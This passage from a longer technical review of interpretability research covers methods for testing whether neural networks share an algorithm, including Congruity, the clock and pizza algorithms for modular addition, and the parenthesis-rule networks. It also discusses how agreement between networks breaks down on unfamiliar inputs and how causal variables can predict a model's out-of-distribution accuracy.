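Sorting pairs of networks this way requires testing whether both networks in a pair run the same algorithm. The methods described so far check whether each network implements an algorithm that someone has already written down, so they don't work when no one has a candidate algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to estimate whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it.

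Sun and Toneva call a high-level model that describes a network an "interpretation", and the network an "implementation" of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For example, renaming the variables of the XNOR circuit gives an equivalent interpretation, because the same networks implement both. Méloux and colleagues found that a single network can fit several incompatible interpretations, so the definition compares whole sets of networks.

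### The Congruity procedure

Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples, with a procedure they call Congruity:

1. Find the parts of each network that do not affect its answers on the task.
2. Make variants of each network by changing only those parts. If the parts really are irrelevant, every variant has the same interpretation as the original.
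3. Take two variants of the first network (siblings) and one variant of the second (an outsider). Run all three on the task and check whether one sibling's activations are closer to the other sibling's or to the outsider's. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error.
4. Do the same with two siblings from the second network and an outsider from the first, and repeat the whole process many times.

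Let $p_1$ be how often the siblings are closer when they come from the first network, and $p_2$ how often they are closer when they come from the second. The score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|.$$

If the two families of variants are indistinguishable, the siblings are closer half the time, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 0.5 and the congruity is 1. If the siblings are always closer, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 1 and the congruity is 0.

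However, the congruity can be 1 even when the two families of variants are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first network's variants are nearly identical and the second's are scattered around them, each closer to that cluster than to the other scattered variants. Then $p_1$ is 1 and $p_2$ is 0, so the congruity is 1. Researchers who use the procedure should therefore look at $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately.

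### Six algorithms for one task

Sun and Toneva first tried Congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, and the other two look for repeated numbers without sorting. For each algorithm, they trained 100 transformers of widely varying sizes, using interchange interventions to make each network follow the algorithm. All 600 networks got at least 96% of cases right, so accuracy barely distinguishes the algorithms.

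Congruity did distinguish them. It was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged only 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. Sun and Toneva suggest that the score could therefore measure degrees of similarity as well as detect a match.

But algorithms with more in common do not always agree more on new inputs. Three of the six, as Sun and Toneva describe them, give these answers:

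| List | Sort, then check that all gaps are equal | Sort, then check that odd and even numbers alternate | Count how many entries are smaller than each one, then check that no two counts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 in any order | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 3, 4, …, 10 | no | no | no |
| 2, 4, 6, …, 20 | yes | no | yes |

The networks' vocabulary stops at 10, so they can't take the last list as input. The algorithms still produce outputs for it, and one of the sorting algorithms gives the same output as the counting algorithm but a different output from the other sorting algorithm.

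### GPT-2 and Pythia

A more realistic test used indirect object identification, the task with Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium solve it with the same circuit, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. These models have attention heads, components that move information between words. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with those from a sentence in which the two names were swapped. Then they compared the variants' activations on 200 sentences.

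The average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them, which fits the earlier findings. Two of the smaller Pythia models had higher scores with GPT-2 models than the other Pythia models did, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why. They hope researchers will be able to study a small model in place of a large one when the two are equivalent.

The models within each family have similar designs and training data, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a shared algorithm from that of a common origin. The list experiment is better evidence on this point because networks with the same algorithm differed greatly in size and shape.

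Scores are also hard to compare across experiments. Sun and Toneva found a congruity of 0.48 between GPT-2's next-word prediction and its labeling of words as nouns, verbs and so on. That is higher than the 0.43 for the sorting group, where every network performed the same task.

### What the theorems cover

Sun and Toneva also prove results that connect activations to interpretations. In one, similar activations imply nearly equivalent interpretations if the two networks' outputs are close on the task and the implementations of each interpretation resemble one another. This guarantee is weak for vague interpretations because their implementations are very different.

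A theorem in the other direction is meant to show that if two networks' activations are very different, their interpretations can't be equivalent, but it appears never to rule out equivalence. The theorem subtracts an allowance from the distance between the activations, and a lemma in the paper's appendix shows that, under the same assumptions, the distance never exceeds the allowance. Another theorem, about Congruity itself, shows roughly that siblings will usually be closer to each other than to an outsider if the differences between the two families are large compared with the differences within each.

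All of these results are about a fixed set of task inputs. The networks' outputs have to be close only on those inputs, and the activations come only from them. For example, the XNOR network and the version with one extra unit have a distance of zero on inputs made of 0s and 1s, but give different answers on (2, 0, 0, 0).

Congruity is also a weak guide to new inputs because it ignores the parts of a network that do nothing on the task. An attention head that plays no role in naming the recipient of a gift may be important for another kind of sentence. Two models could have a congruity of 1 on this task but differ in the parts they use for other sentences.

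### Choosing a level of description

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium run the same algorithm only at a certain level of detail. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the algorithm in three steps: some heads detect the repeated name, others send a signal to ignore it, and a third group attends to the remaining names. This description fits both models because it omits a difference between them. The circuit in GPT-2 medium also includes a head that attends only to the second appearance of the repeated name and makes that name a less likely answer, while its counterparts in GPT-2 small behave differently.

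Sun and Toneva prove that researchers have to fix a level of abstraction before comparing two networks. Otherwise, any two networks that give the same answers on the task count as equivalent, because the one-step model "return the right answer" is an abstraction of both. In Congruity, the researcher sets the level by choosing which parts of the network to change, and Sun and Toneva note that surprisingly little research covers how to choose them.

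Computer scientists face the same problem with ordinary programs. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule can determine which programs express the same algorithm. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One version uses remainders, and the other repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the differences are 30, 12, 6 and 6. Both versions return 6. They look like different algorithms if division counts as a single step, but the difference disappears on a machine that divides by repeated subtraction. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* says that whether two programs express the same algorithm is "really a subjective decision".

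Whether two programs run the same algorithm is less subjective when the purpose is prediction. The remainder and subtraction versions of Euclid's algorithm both work for all positive whole numbers, but they differ on 6 and 0. Dividing 0 by 6 leaves no remainder, so the remainder version returns 6 immediately, while the subtraction version subtracts 0 from 6 forever. To predict what a program does with zero, you have to know which version it uses.

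### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have had a similar dispute about networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 is 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and concluded that the transformers had learned two different algorithms. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, with the number $a$ at angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of 1/59 of a full turn. A network typically uses several circles with different values of $w$.

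The clock algorithm adds the two angles. The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle, and works out the answer from that point's direction. Each algorithm gives every possible answer $c$ a score and picks the highest. For a single circle, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

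The extra factor in the pizza formula is the averaged point's distance from the center. It is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are equal and shrinks as they move toward opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs average to the center, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor can still fall to about 0.03, where the algorithm tolerates little noise.

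The clock algorithm has to multiply, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute. So transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, and those with attention fixed at a constant tended to learn the pizza algorithm.

Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another, so using several circles can correct the errors from any one of them. The networks' accuracy differed when Zhong and colleagues removed some of the circles. With three left, the pizza network's accuracy was 91.4%, while the clock network's was still 100%. With only one, the pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero at certain values of $a - b$, as its formula predicts.

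### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

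This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime, but the networks do something similar. Each neuron in the first layer responds to a group of numbers near one another on one circle. Neurons for other circles respond to other groups, and the right answer is the number the groups have in common. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in both kinds of transformer and in simpler networks without attention. They also proved that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

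For that proof, they model a network's score for the answer $c$ as a sum with one term for each circle:

$$h(c) = \sum_{\ell} \cos(w_\ell(a+b-c)).$$

This is the clock formula added up over the circles, without the factor that depends on $a - b$. It gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, so it predicts the answers of both networks when all their circles are intact. But it gives the same scores to all pairs with the same sum, so it can't predict which of those pairs the pizza network will get wrong after someone removes some circles. With the factor restored, the formula would predict those errors but would no longer fit the clock network.

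The omission doesn't affect ordinary answers here, because both networks get all 3,481 possible pairs of numbers right and differ only after someone modifies the networks. On a task with untested inputs, the missing detail could determine the answer, as it does when the two versions of Euclid's method receive a zero.

Some of the same researchers have since made the stronger claim that the clock algorithm does not arise in practice at all (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, the first-layer neurons for a given circle represented pairs of numbers as points on a flat disc, which is what averaging produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks mostly showed the same pattern. The exception was a design that receives the two numbers'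 vectors side by side. Its neurons represented the pairs as points on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The researchers put the torus in the same class as the disc because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc.

They may be right about the first layer. But Zhong and colleagues' two networks responded differently to the removal of circles, so the networks must differ somewhere that affects the result of that test, whether or not the difference counts as a separate algorithm.

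Networks can differ in important ways even when their algorithms match more closely than this. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 with several training methods and found the same circle-based algorithm each time. A standard method concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of the first layer's 256 neurons, while a modified method spread it over the equivalent of about 254. On pairs not seen in training, average accuracy was 99.8% for the concentrated version and 97.6% for the spread-out one. Two networks with those accuracies can disagree on at most 2.6% of the new pairs.

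The two versions differed more when Sager and colleagues changed the networks. The spread-out version lost less accuracy when they deleted neurons at random, but the concentrated version learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly unused. Such spare neurons help predict how quickly a network will learn the next task, though few people would count them as part of an algorithm.

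## Experiments in which agreement breaks on new inputs

Networks with the same design and training data can match closely on familiar inputs but differ sharply on unfamiliar ones. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples, but they differed in the order of those examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

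On new sentence pairs from the same source, every copy got between 83.6% and 84.8% right. The copies also tended to make the same mistakes. On average, two copies disagreed on 6.9% of the pairs, although error rates of about 16% would have allowed them to disagree on as many as 32%.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs for which a common shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second if it contains all of the second's words. By this rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" would imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the best copy got 66% right and the worst got none. HANS allows only two answers, so those two copies disagreed on 66% of the pairs.

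The copies behaved alike on some unfamiliar inputs. Where the shortcut happens to give the right answer, every copy scored at least 93% in each of the three main categories. The copies also agreed, but on the wrong answer, for most pairs that reverse who did what in a passive sentence, and none got more than 4% of these right.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the weights of the copies that coped with the new sentences and those that failed in separate basins, which are regions of low training error separated by settings with higher error. Training runs of the same kind of image model can also generalize differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), two kinds of pretrained model generalized well in most of five training runs, but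 one or two runs did much worse on all three sets of unfamiliar images. The runs differed only in the order of the training data.

These comparisons are behavioral tests, the weakest case of causal abstraction, so they leave open whether copies that split had shared any internal variables.

### Counting or nesting

In a larger experiment, described in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses and also examined the networks' internals. A network could learn the counting rule, which accepts a string if it has as many closing as opening parentheses, or the nesting rule, which also requires the parentheses to be properly nested. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so either rule would classify all of them correctly.

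| String | Where it appears | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First symbol is "(" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | training | accept | accept | accept |
| `())))(` | training | reject | reject | accept |
| `())(()` | new inputs only | accept | reject | accept |
| `))()((` | new inputs only | accept | reject | reject |

The networks had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training. For each combination of settings, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 15 networks with different starting weights and data orders. All 270 networks got at least 99% of familiar strings right.

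When tested on 1,000 new strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but improper nesting, the networks fell into three clusters. One accepted nearly all the strings, as the counting rule requires, and another mostly rejected them, as the nesting rule requires. The third, with 18 networks, accepted strings that began with "(" and rejected strings that began with ")".

The clusters do not fit the two rules exactly. On every new string, 66 networks matched the counting rule, but only three matched the nesting rule, and 28 matched the nesting rule on at least 90% of the strings. Many of the deeper networks gave mixed answers that neither rule predicts.

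One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, two-layer networks tended toward it, and three-layer networks varied most. In the most extreme cases, the share of new strings that a network rejected changed by more than 90 percentage points when only the random starting weights or only the random data order differed.

### The first-symbol networks

All 18 first-symbol networks had one layer and no weight decay. They can't be using the same rule on familiar strings as on new ones, because that rule would accept half of the strings they should reject. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the rule comes from a vestigial circuit, a mechanism that was useful early in training and that the network later learned to suppress only on familiar strings. Two findings support this: many one-layer networks that ended up counting seemed to pass through a first-symbol stage, and every one-layer network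 with weight decay ended up counting.

A network could produce the same behavior without any suppression by following a single rule, which accepts a string only if the counts are equal and the first symbol is "(". Every properly nested string begins with "(", so this rule gets all the training strings right. The new strings always have equal counts, so only the first symbol matters. On either account, the first-symbol check affects answers only on the new strings, where it decides all of them.

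### Attention heads that predict a rule and work against it

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues asked whether they could predict a network's rule from its activations on familiar strings alone. They looked at how each attention head distributed its attention when the network reached the end of the string. They called a position a violation if more closing than opening parentheses had appeared by that point, which rules out proper nesting. Some heads reliably gave more attention to violations than to other positions, or the reverse.

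Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with at least one of these heads rejected more than half of the new strings. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so the method missed the rest.

The training settings alone predicted even better than the heads, as long as networks with the same settings had already been tested. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a network that followed the nesting rule above one that did not. The settings gave the correct ranking 95% of the time and the heads 85%. For combinations of depth and weight decay that were absent from the earlier data, accuracy fell to 54% for the settings, close to guessing, and to 73% for the heads.

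Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by ablating the attention pattern, making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with heads that favored violations on the new strings then followed the rule less often, while networks with heads that favored the other positions followed it more often. Heads of this second type were just as common in nesting networks, even though their attention pattern was pushing the answer away from the nesting rule. They may be a side effect of learning the rule, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

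This reversal appears only when heads are sorted by what they do on the new strings. When they are sorted by what they do on familiar strings, both types tend to support the nesting rule. This may be partly because some heads change roles between familiar and new strings. The most common type on familiar strings favors violations if the last position is a violation, and non-violations otherwise. The new strings all end with equal counts, so their last position is never a violation and these heads should favor non-violations, but a quarter of them consistently favored violations.

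Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed behavior on new strings a great deal. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

A similar predictor exists among 79 larger models that turn statements into questions. The statement "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a model that always moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Doesn't". The training sentences fit both rules, and all 79 models handled familiar sentences perfectly but split into two groups on new ones. Of the 59 models with a head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary verb, 76% mostly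 moved the right verb. Ablating these heads changed average accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point and had no effect on familiar ones.

An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. The experiments don't show a particular causal abstraction failing, because Li, Kaufmann and colleagues did not verify one with interchange interventions. But verifying one on familiar strings would not solve the problem, since a head could pass every test there and still behave differently on strings with equal counts but bad nesting.

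### Simplified copies of a network

A description can also stop matching the network it was made from. Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the directions in which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran such simplified versions as networks in their own right. The simplification is the only difference between the copy and the original, so it must cause any disagreement between them.

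The main network Friedman and colleagues studied was a two-layer transformer that predicts closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To choose the right type, it has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. An attention head in the second layer does this by comparing a vector for the current position (the query) with a vector for each earlier position (a key). Friedman and colleagues collected these 32-dimensional vectors from 1,000 training strings and kept only the four directions in which the vectors varied most.

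The copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose sequence of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, even when the types of bracket were different. On strings with new sequences, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy often gave different answers.

The errors suggest why. Two of the strongest features in the original vectors were the approximate nesting depth and whether that depth was odd or even. A simplified copy tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one, so it had kept the odd-even distinction but lost some precision about depth, which rarely mattered on the familiar sequences.

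The familiar test set was also unusually easy. Long sequences almost never repeat, so none of its strings had more than 30 symbols. When Friedman and colleagues drew a fresh sample from the source of the training data, almost all of it consisted of new sequences, and the results were nearly identical to those on long strings with new sequences. So the copy failed on typical in-distribution strings too, and its excellent score came from a small, unrepresentative part of the distribution.

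Simplifying a network can also make it look more accurate than it is. In another copy, the second layer gave all its attention to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading some of it elsewhere. This change didn't depend on any data. The copy matched the original well on both familiar and new sequences, but on strings nested more deeply than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, which got about 75% right. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still answered wrongly because it gave too much to others. Someone who used the copy to predict the original's answers would have missed some of these errors.

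### The same gap in computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger transformers that predict the next character in a computer program. They trained the models on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified copies matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java.

The difference was larger for predictions that require a precise rule, such as repeating a name from earlier in the program, than for spaces and common keywords. In the most extreme case, a copy with a single head simplified to 16 of its 64 dimensions agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61% in another language. That head seemed to help the network copy earlier text.

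The copies showed no clear gap from the original models on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. In a task that translates instructions into commands, the copies also did about as well as the originals when the verb "jump" appeared in new combinations, but they did slightly worse on longer sequences.

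Friedman and colleagues suggest that choosing the directions using a wider range of data would close some of these gaps. Others might remain, because a feature can matter for new inputs even if it accounts for little of the variation in the activations.

### An algorithm that works for short lists

Similar failures happen when researchers use interchange interventions to test high-level causal models, although the simplified copies were not models of that kind. Suppose a language model reads that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, and must then say who loves pie. The standard explanation was that the model finds the position of the clause that mentions pie, which is second here, and retrieves the name from that position. Interchange interventions had supported this explanation for lists of two or three clauses.

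Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested it on lists of 20. They designed pairs of inputs for which different explanations predict different results. In a shorter version, the base input says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the source, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. The researchers then replace activations at the end of the base input with those from the source:

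- If the activations hold a position, the answer becomes "jam", from the second clause of the base.
- If they hold the name in the question, it becomes "ale", which is what Ann loves in the base.
- If they point directly to the answer, it becomes "pie".

The model usually gave the answer that position predicted for clauses near the start or end of the list, but did so only about 20% of the time for clauses in the middle. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one of the smaller models, a description that combined all three mechanisms had a similarity of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the model's actual probabilities after a swap. The position-only description averaged 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability.

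A model can answer correctly even when a description of how it works fails. Li, Tan and colleagues studied the same kind of task with lists of ten clauses. The model answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, but swaps in both directions gave the result that the position-only explanation predicts for only 24% of input pairs. Using a method that looks for groups of inputs on which swaps work, they found that the explanation worked for the first three clauses and the last one, and failed for the six in between. In ordinary runs all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the model can still answer correctly when one of them is unreliable.

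They also studied a subspace that was supposed to hold a city's main language. Its IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% when both cities in a swap were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. These high scores are weak evidence that the subspace holds language, because swapping between two English-speaking cities replaces English with English, and a subspace with no information about language would also pass.

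### How a match breaks

Four mechanisms account for most of these failures, and they differ in how easily a researcher could find them before trying new inputs.

| Mechanism | During testing | On new inputs | Can researchers find it without new inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map or simplification fits only the test data | It captures every distinction that matters | The network uses distinctions that it leaves out | Sometimes, by examining what it discards |
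| A part is silent | It has no effect on the answer | It changes the answer | Sometimes, by reading the weights |
| Two parts do the same job | Removing one has little effect | One fails, so the answer depends on the other | Often, by removing both or making them conflict |
| A part changes roles | It does one job consistently | It does a different job | Only if they understand what controls its role |

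A network with two redundant parts is the most promising case. Suppose units $u$ and $v$ both carry the right answer, 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting only $u$ to 0 leaves the output correct because $v$ still carries the answer. Setting both to 0 changes every answer that should be 1 to 0, which reveals the output's dependence on these units without any new input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did something similar by choosing swaps that made three mechanisms disagree.

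Silent parts are harder to find because swaps can't reveal units like the extra one in the altered XNOR network. Reading the weights shows that such a unit exists, but in a large network nobody can check every unusual combination of inputs that might activate it. Role changes are even harder to find because the relevant condition may never vary during testing. In the parenthesis experiment, for example, no familiar string had both equal counts and bad nesting.

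Only some of these mechanisms make two networks disagree. If a map leaves out a distinction that both networks use in the same way, the shared description will fail for both, but their answers will still match. Friedman and colleagues trained their bracket network three times with different starting weights, and all three versions handled new sequences almost perfectly, although the simplified copies did not. But if only one of two networks has a silent part, they will disagree on any input that activates it and changes that network's answer.

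### The nearest thing to a direct test

None of these experiments compares the answers of two networks with the same verified intermediate variables on unfamiliar inputs, and there seems to be no published experiment designed to do so. The closest result is in the paper where Geiger and colleagues introduced training with interchange interventions.

In one experiment, image networks were trained on grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer: top right for 0 to 3, bottom left for 4 to 6, and bottom right for 7 to 9. In the training images, certain digits never appeared in certain positions. For example, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3. The test images included the missing combinations.

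The high-level model has a variable for each of the four digits. The alignment map matches each variable to the quarter of an early layer directly above that digit. Because Geiger and colleagues chose the map in advance and used it for every network, a flexible map can't explain the high scores.

| Training method | Accuracy, training images | IIA, training images | Accuracy, test images | IIA, test images |
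|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.10% | 88.80% | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Swaps within each position | 99.41% | 99.47% | 0.09% | 16.88% |
| Swaps within and between positions | 99.60% | 99.00% | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Extra images made by swapping digits | 99.40% | 98.90% | 90.90% | 92.00% |

The middle two rows come close to the comparison needed to answer this question. Both networks fit the same algorithm under the same map, with an IIA of at least 99% on the training images. One was right on almost 94% of the test images and the other on almost none, so they disagreed on at least 93.8% of them.

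The difference probably comes from which swaps each network was trained on. A swap within the top-right position can only insert a digit that already appeared there in training, so it never produces a 2 at the top right. A swap between positions can take a 2 from the bottom left and insert it at the top right, which trains the later layers on combinations that no training image contained. In effect, the second network had to follow the algorithm over a wider domain, which included much of what the test images required.

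This is only one comparison, and Geiger and colleagues report a single figure for each training method, without the variation between runs. The two networks also had different training objectives, so the result can't show how often networks that differ only in their random seeds would disagree on new inputs. Still, it shows that trained networks, as well as hand-built ones, can share a nearly exact abstraction on familiar inputs and disagree almost completely on new ones.

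The last two networks in the table shared the abstraction and mostly agreed, with both right on at least 84.8% of the test images. In another of the paper's experiments, networks agreed without sharing an abstraction. A version of BERT trained on extra examples classified the relation between sentences almost perfectly but had a very low IIA for the proposed algorithm, while a version trained with swaps had accuracy and IIA close to 100%.

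A proper test would compare equally related pairs of networks with and without a shared algorithm, and the 270 public parenthesis networks would be a good place to start. A researcher could search each network, using only familiar strings, for a variable that records whether closing parentheses have ever outnumbered opening ones, then compare the networks' answers on the new strings.

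## When internal variables do predict behavior on new inputs

An abstraction checked only on familiar inputs can still help predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Meta's open language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They located variables that the model used to answer ordinary questions correctly, then changed the questions and used the same variables to predict which of the new answers would be right.

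The study used five tasks and changed the input of each in two ways. The changes kept the task the same but made the model less accurate.

| Task | Changes to the input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price lies between two limits | Different currency sign; typos | 96% | 91%; 80% |
| Say who receives a gift | Chinese names; reworded question | 98% | 83%; 71% |
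| Name the country a city is in | Another language; different example cities | 90% | 86%; 78% |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions (a test called MMLU) | New labels for the options; an extra, misleading option | 65% | 60%; 55% |
| Obey an instruction not to identify Harry Potter passages | Longer passages; reworded question | 97% | 96%; 92% |

Huang and colleagues took a high-level model for each task from earlier research. The gift task is indirect object identification, and its high-level model has one intermediate variable, which is whether the answer is the first or second person named.

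### Counterfactual simulation

Their more successful method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether that variable can reproduce the model's answer in a different context. Suppose the new input says that Juana and Kristi were working at the school and Kristi decided to give a book to someone, and the model answers "Juana". The method then works as follows:

1. Using only familiar inputs that the model answers correctly, find the subspace that holds the variable, with distributed alignment search.
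2. Run the model on the new input and save the contents of that subspace. The model chose the first name, so they should hold "first".
3. Pick a familiar input that the model answers correctly, such as one where Ann and Tom are at the office and Ann gives away a pen. The normal answer is "Tom", the second name.
4. Run the model on this familiar input, but with the subspace's contents from the new one. If they do hold "first", the answer should change to "Ann".
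5. Repeat this with other familiar inputs and count how often the expected answer appears.

With $k$ familiar inputs $b_1, \dots, b_k$ and a new input $x$, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\pi(L_{b_j\leftarrow x}) = H_{b_j\leftarrow v(x)}\big].$$

This resembles the formula for IIA, except that every swap uses the same source, $x$. The value $v(x)$ comes from the model's own answer to $x$, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

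Huang and colleagues assume that the model is probably right when it reaches an answer the same way it does on familiar inputs. If the answer came from somewhere else, the variable shouldn't be able to reproduce it. But the method gives a wrong answer a high score if the subspace holds the wrong position and the model uses it.

Their other method, value probing, needs no swaps once they have found the subspace. They train a linear classifier on familiar inputs to distinguish the variable's values, here "first" and "second". If the classifier is unsure which value a new input has, they predict that the model will answer incorrectly.

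### How well the predictions worked

Huang and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

The earlier methods used either the model's confidence in its answer or a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using activations. With Chinese names, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for confidence and 0.607 for a classifier applied to activations at the prompt's last token. That classifier's score fell from 0.822 on ordinary inputs to 0.444, worse than guessing, when the gift question was reworded. On longer Harry Potter passages, confidence scored higher than counterfactual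 simulation, 0.931 to 0.860.

An extra experiment made the change progressively harder. The prompt gave two example cities from one country, then asked about a city somewhere else. With examples from Vietnam, the model got 89% right, and the best confidence measure and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy dropped to 72% and the confidence measure's score fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

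On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation had no advantage over confidence, scoring 0.785 against 0.810. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, which share little except the multiple-choice format. The high-level model therefore describes how the language model selects an option but not how it works out the answer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behavior. Their results support predicting from those features but don't rule out predicting from features the model doesn't use, since Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found attention heads that predicted a network's rule without implementing it.

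### When a high IIA stops helping

Huang and colleagues also compared different places in the model where a variable might be. Places with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but only until IIA approached 1. Some early layers had a very high IIA but predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these early variables easily, whether or not its final answer is right.

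For example, a model might correctly register that a price is above the lower limit and then make a mistake about the upper one. Swaps of the first variable could work almost every time without revealing that mistake. Two models could share this variable with an IIA near 100% and still differ in the later steps, where the errors happen. If two locations have a similar IIA, Huang and colleagues would prefer the one that better predicts correctness. This seems a sensible extra test for comparing networks.

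Their study predicts when one model is right, not whether two models agree. When a question has a single right answer, two models that are both right must agree, but two that are both wrong may give different answers. The method also requires running the model on each new input, so it would be simpler to check whether two models agree by comparing their answers.

Huang and colleagues found that a subspace identified on familiar inputs often keeps its role when names, language and wording change. This is some reason to expect that an abstraction shared by two models will survive similar changes in both, but they did not test any pairs of models.

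The tasks were also simple. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test on olympiad mathematics. Entrants get a problem that a model solves and must predict, partly from the model's activations, whether it will also solve variants with different numbers or wording. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier based on activations was right 58% of the time and one based on confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither used a causal variable, so these trials don't show whether one would help. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) suggests another measure that might help, the size of the smallest internal change that would alter an answer.

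### An alignment that carried over in Alpaca

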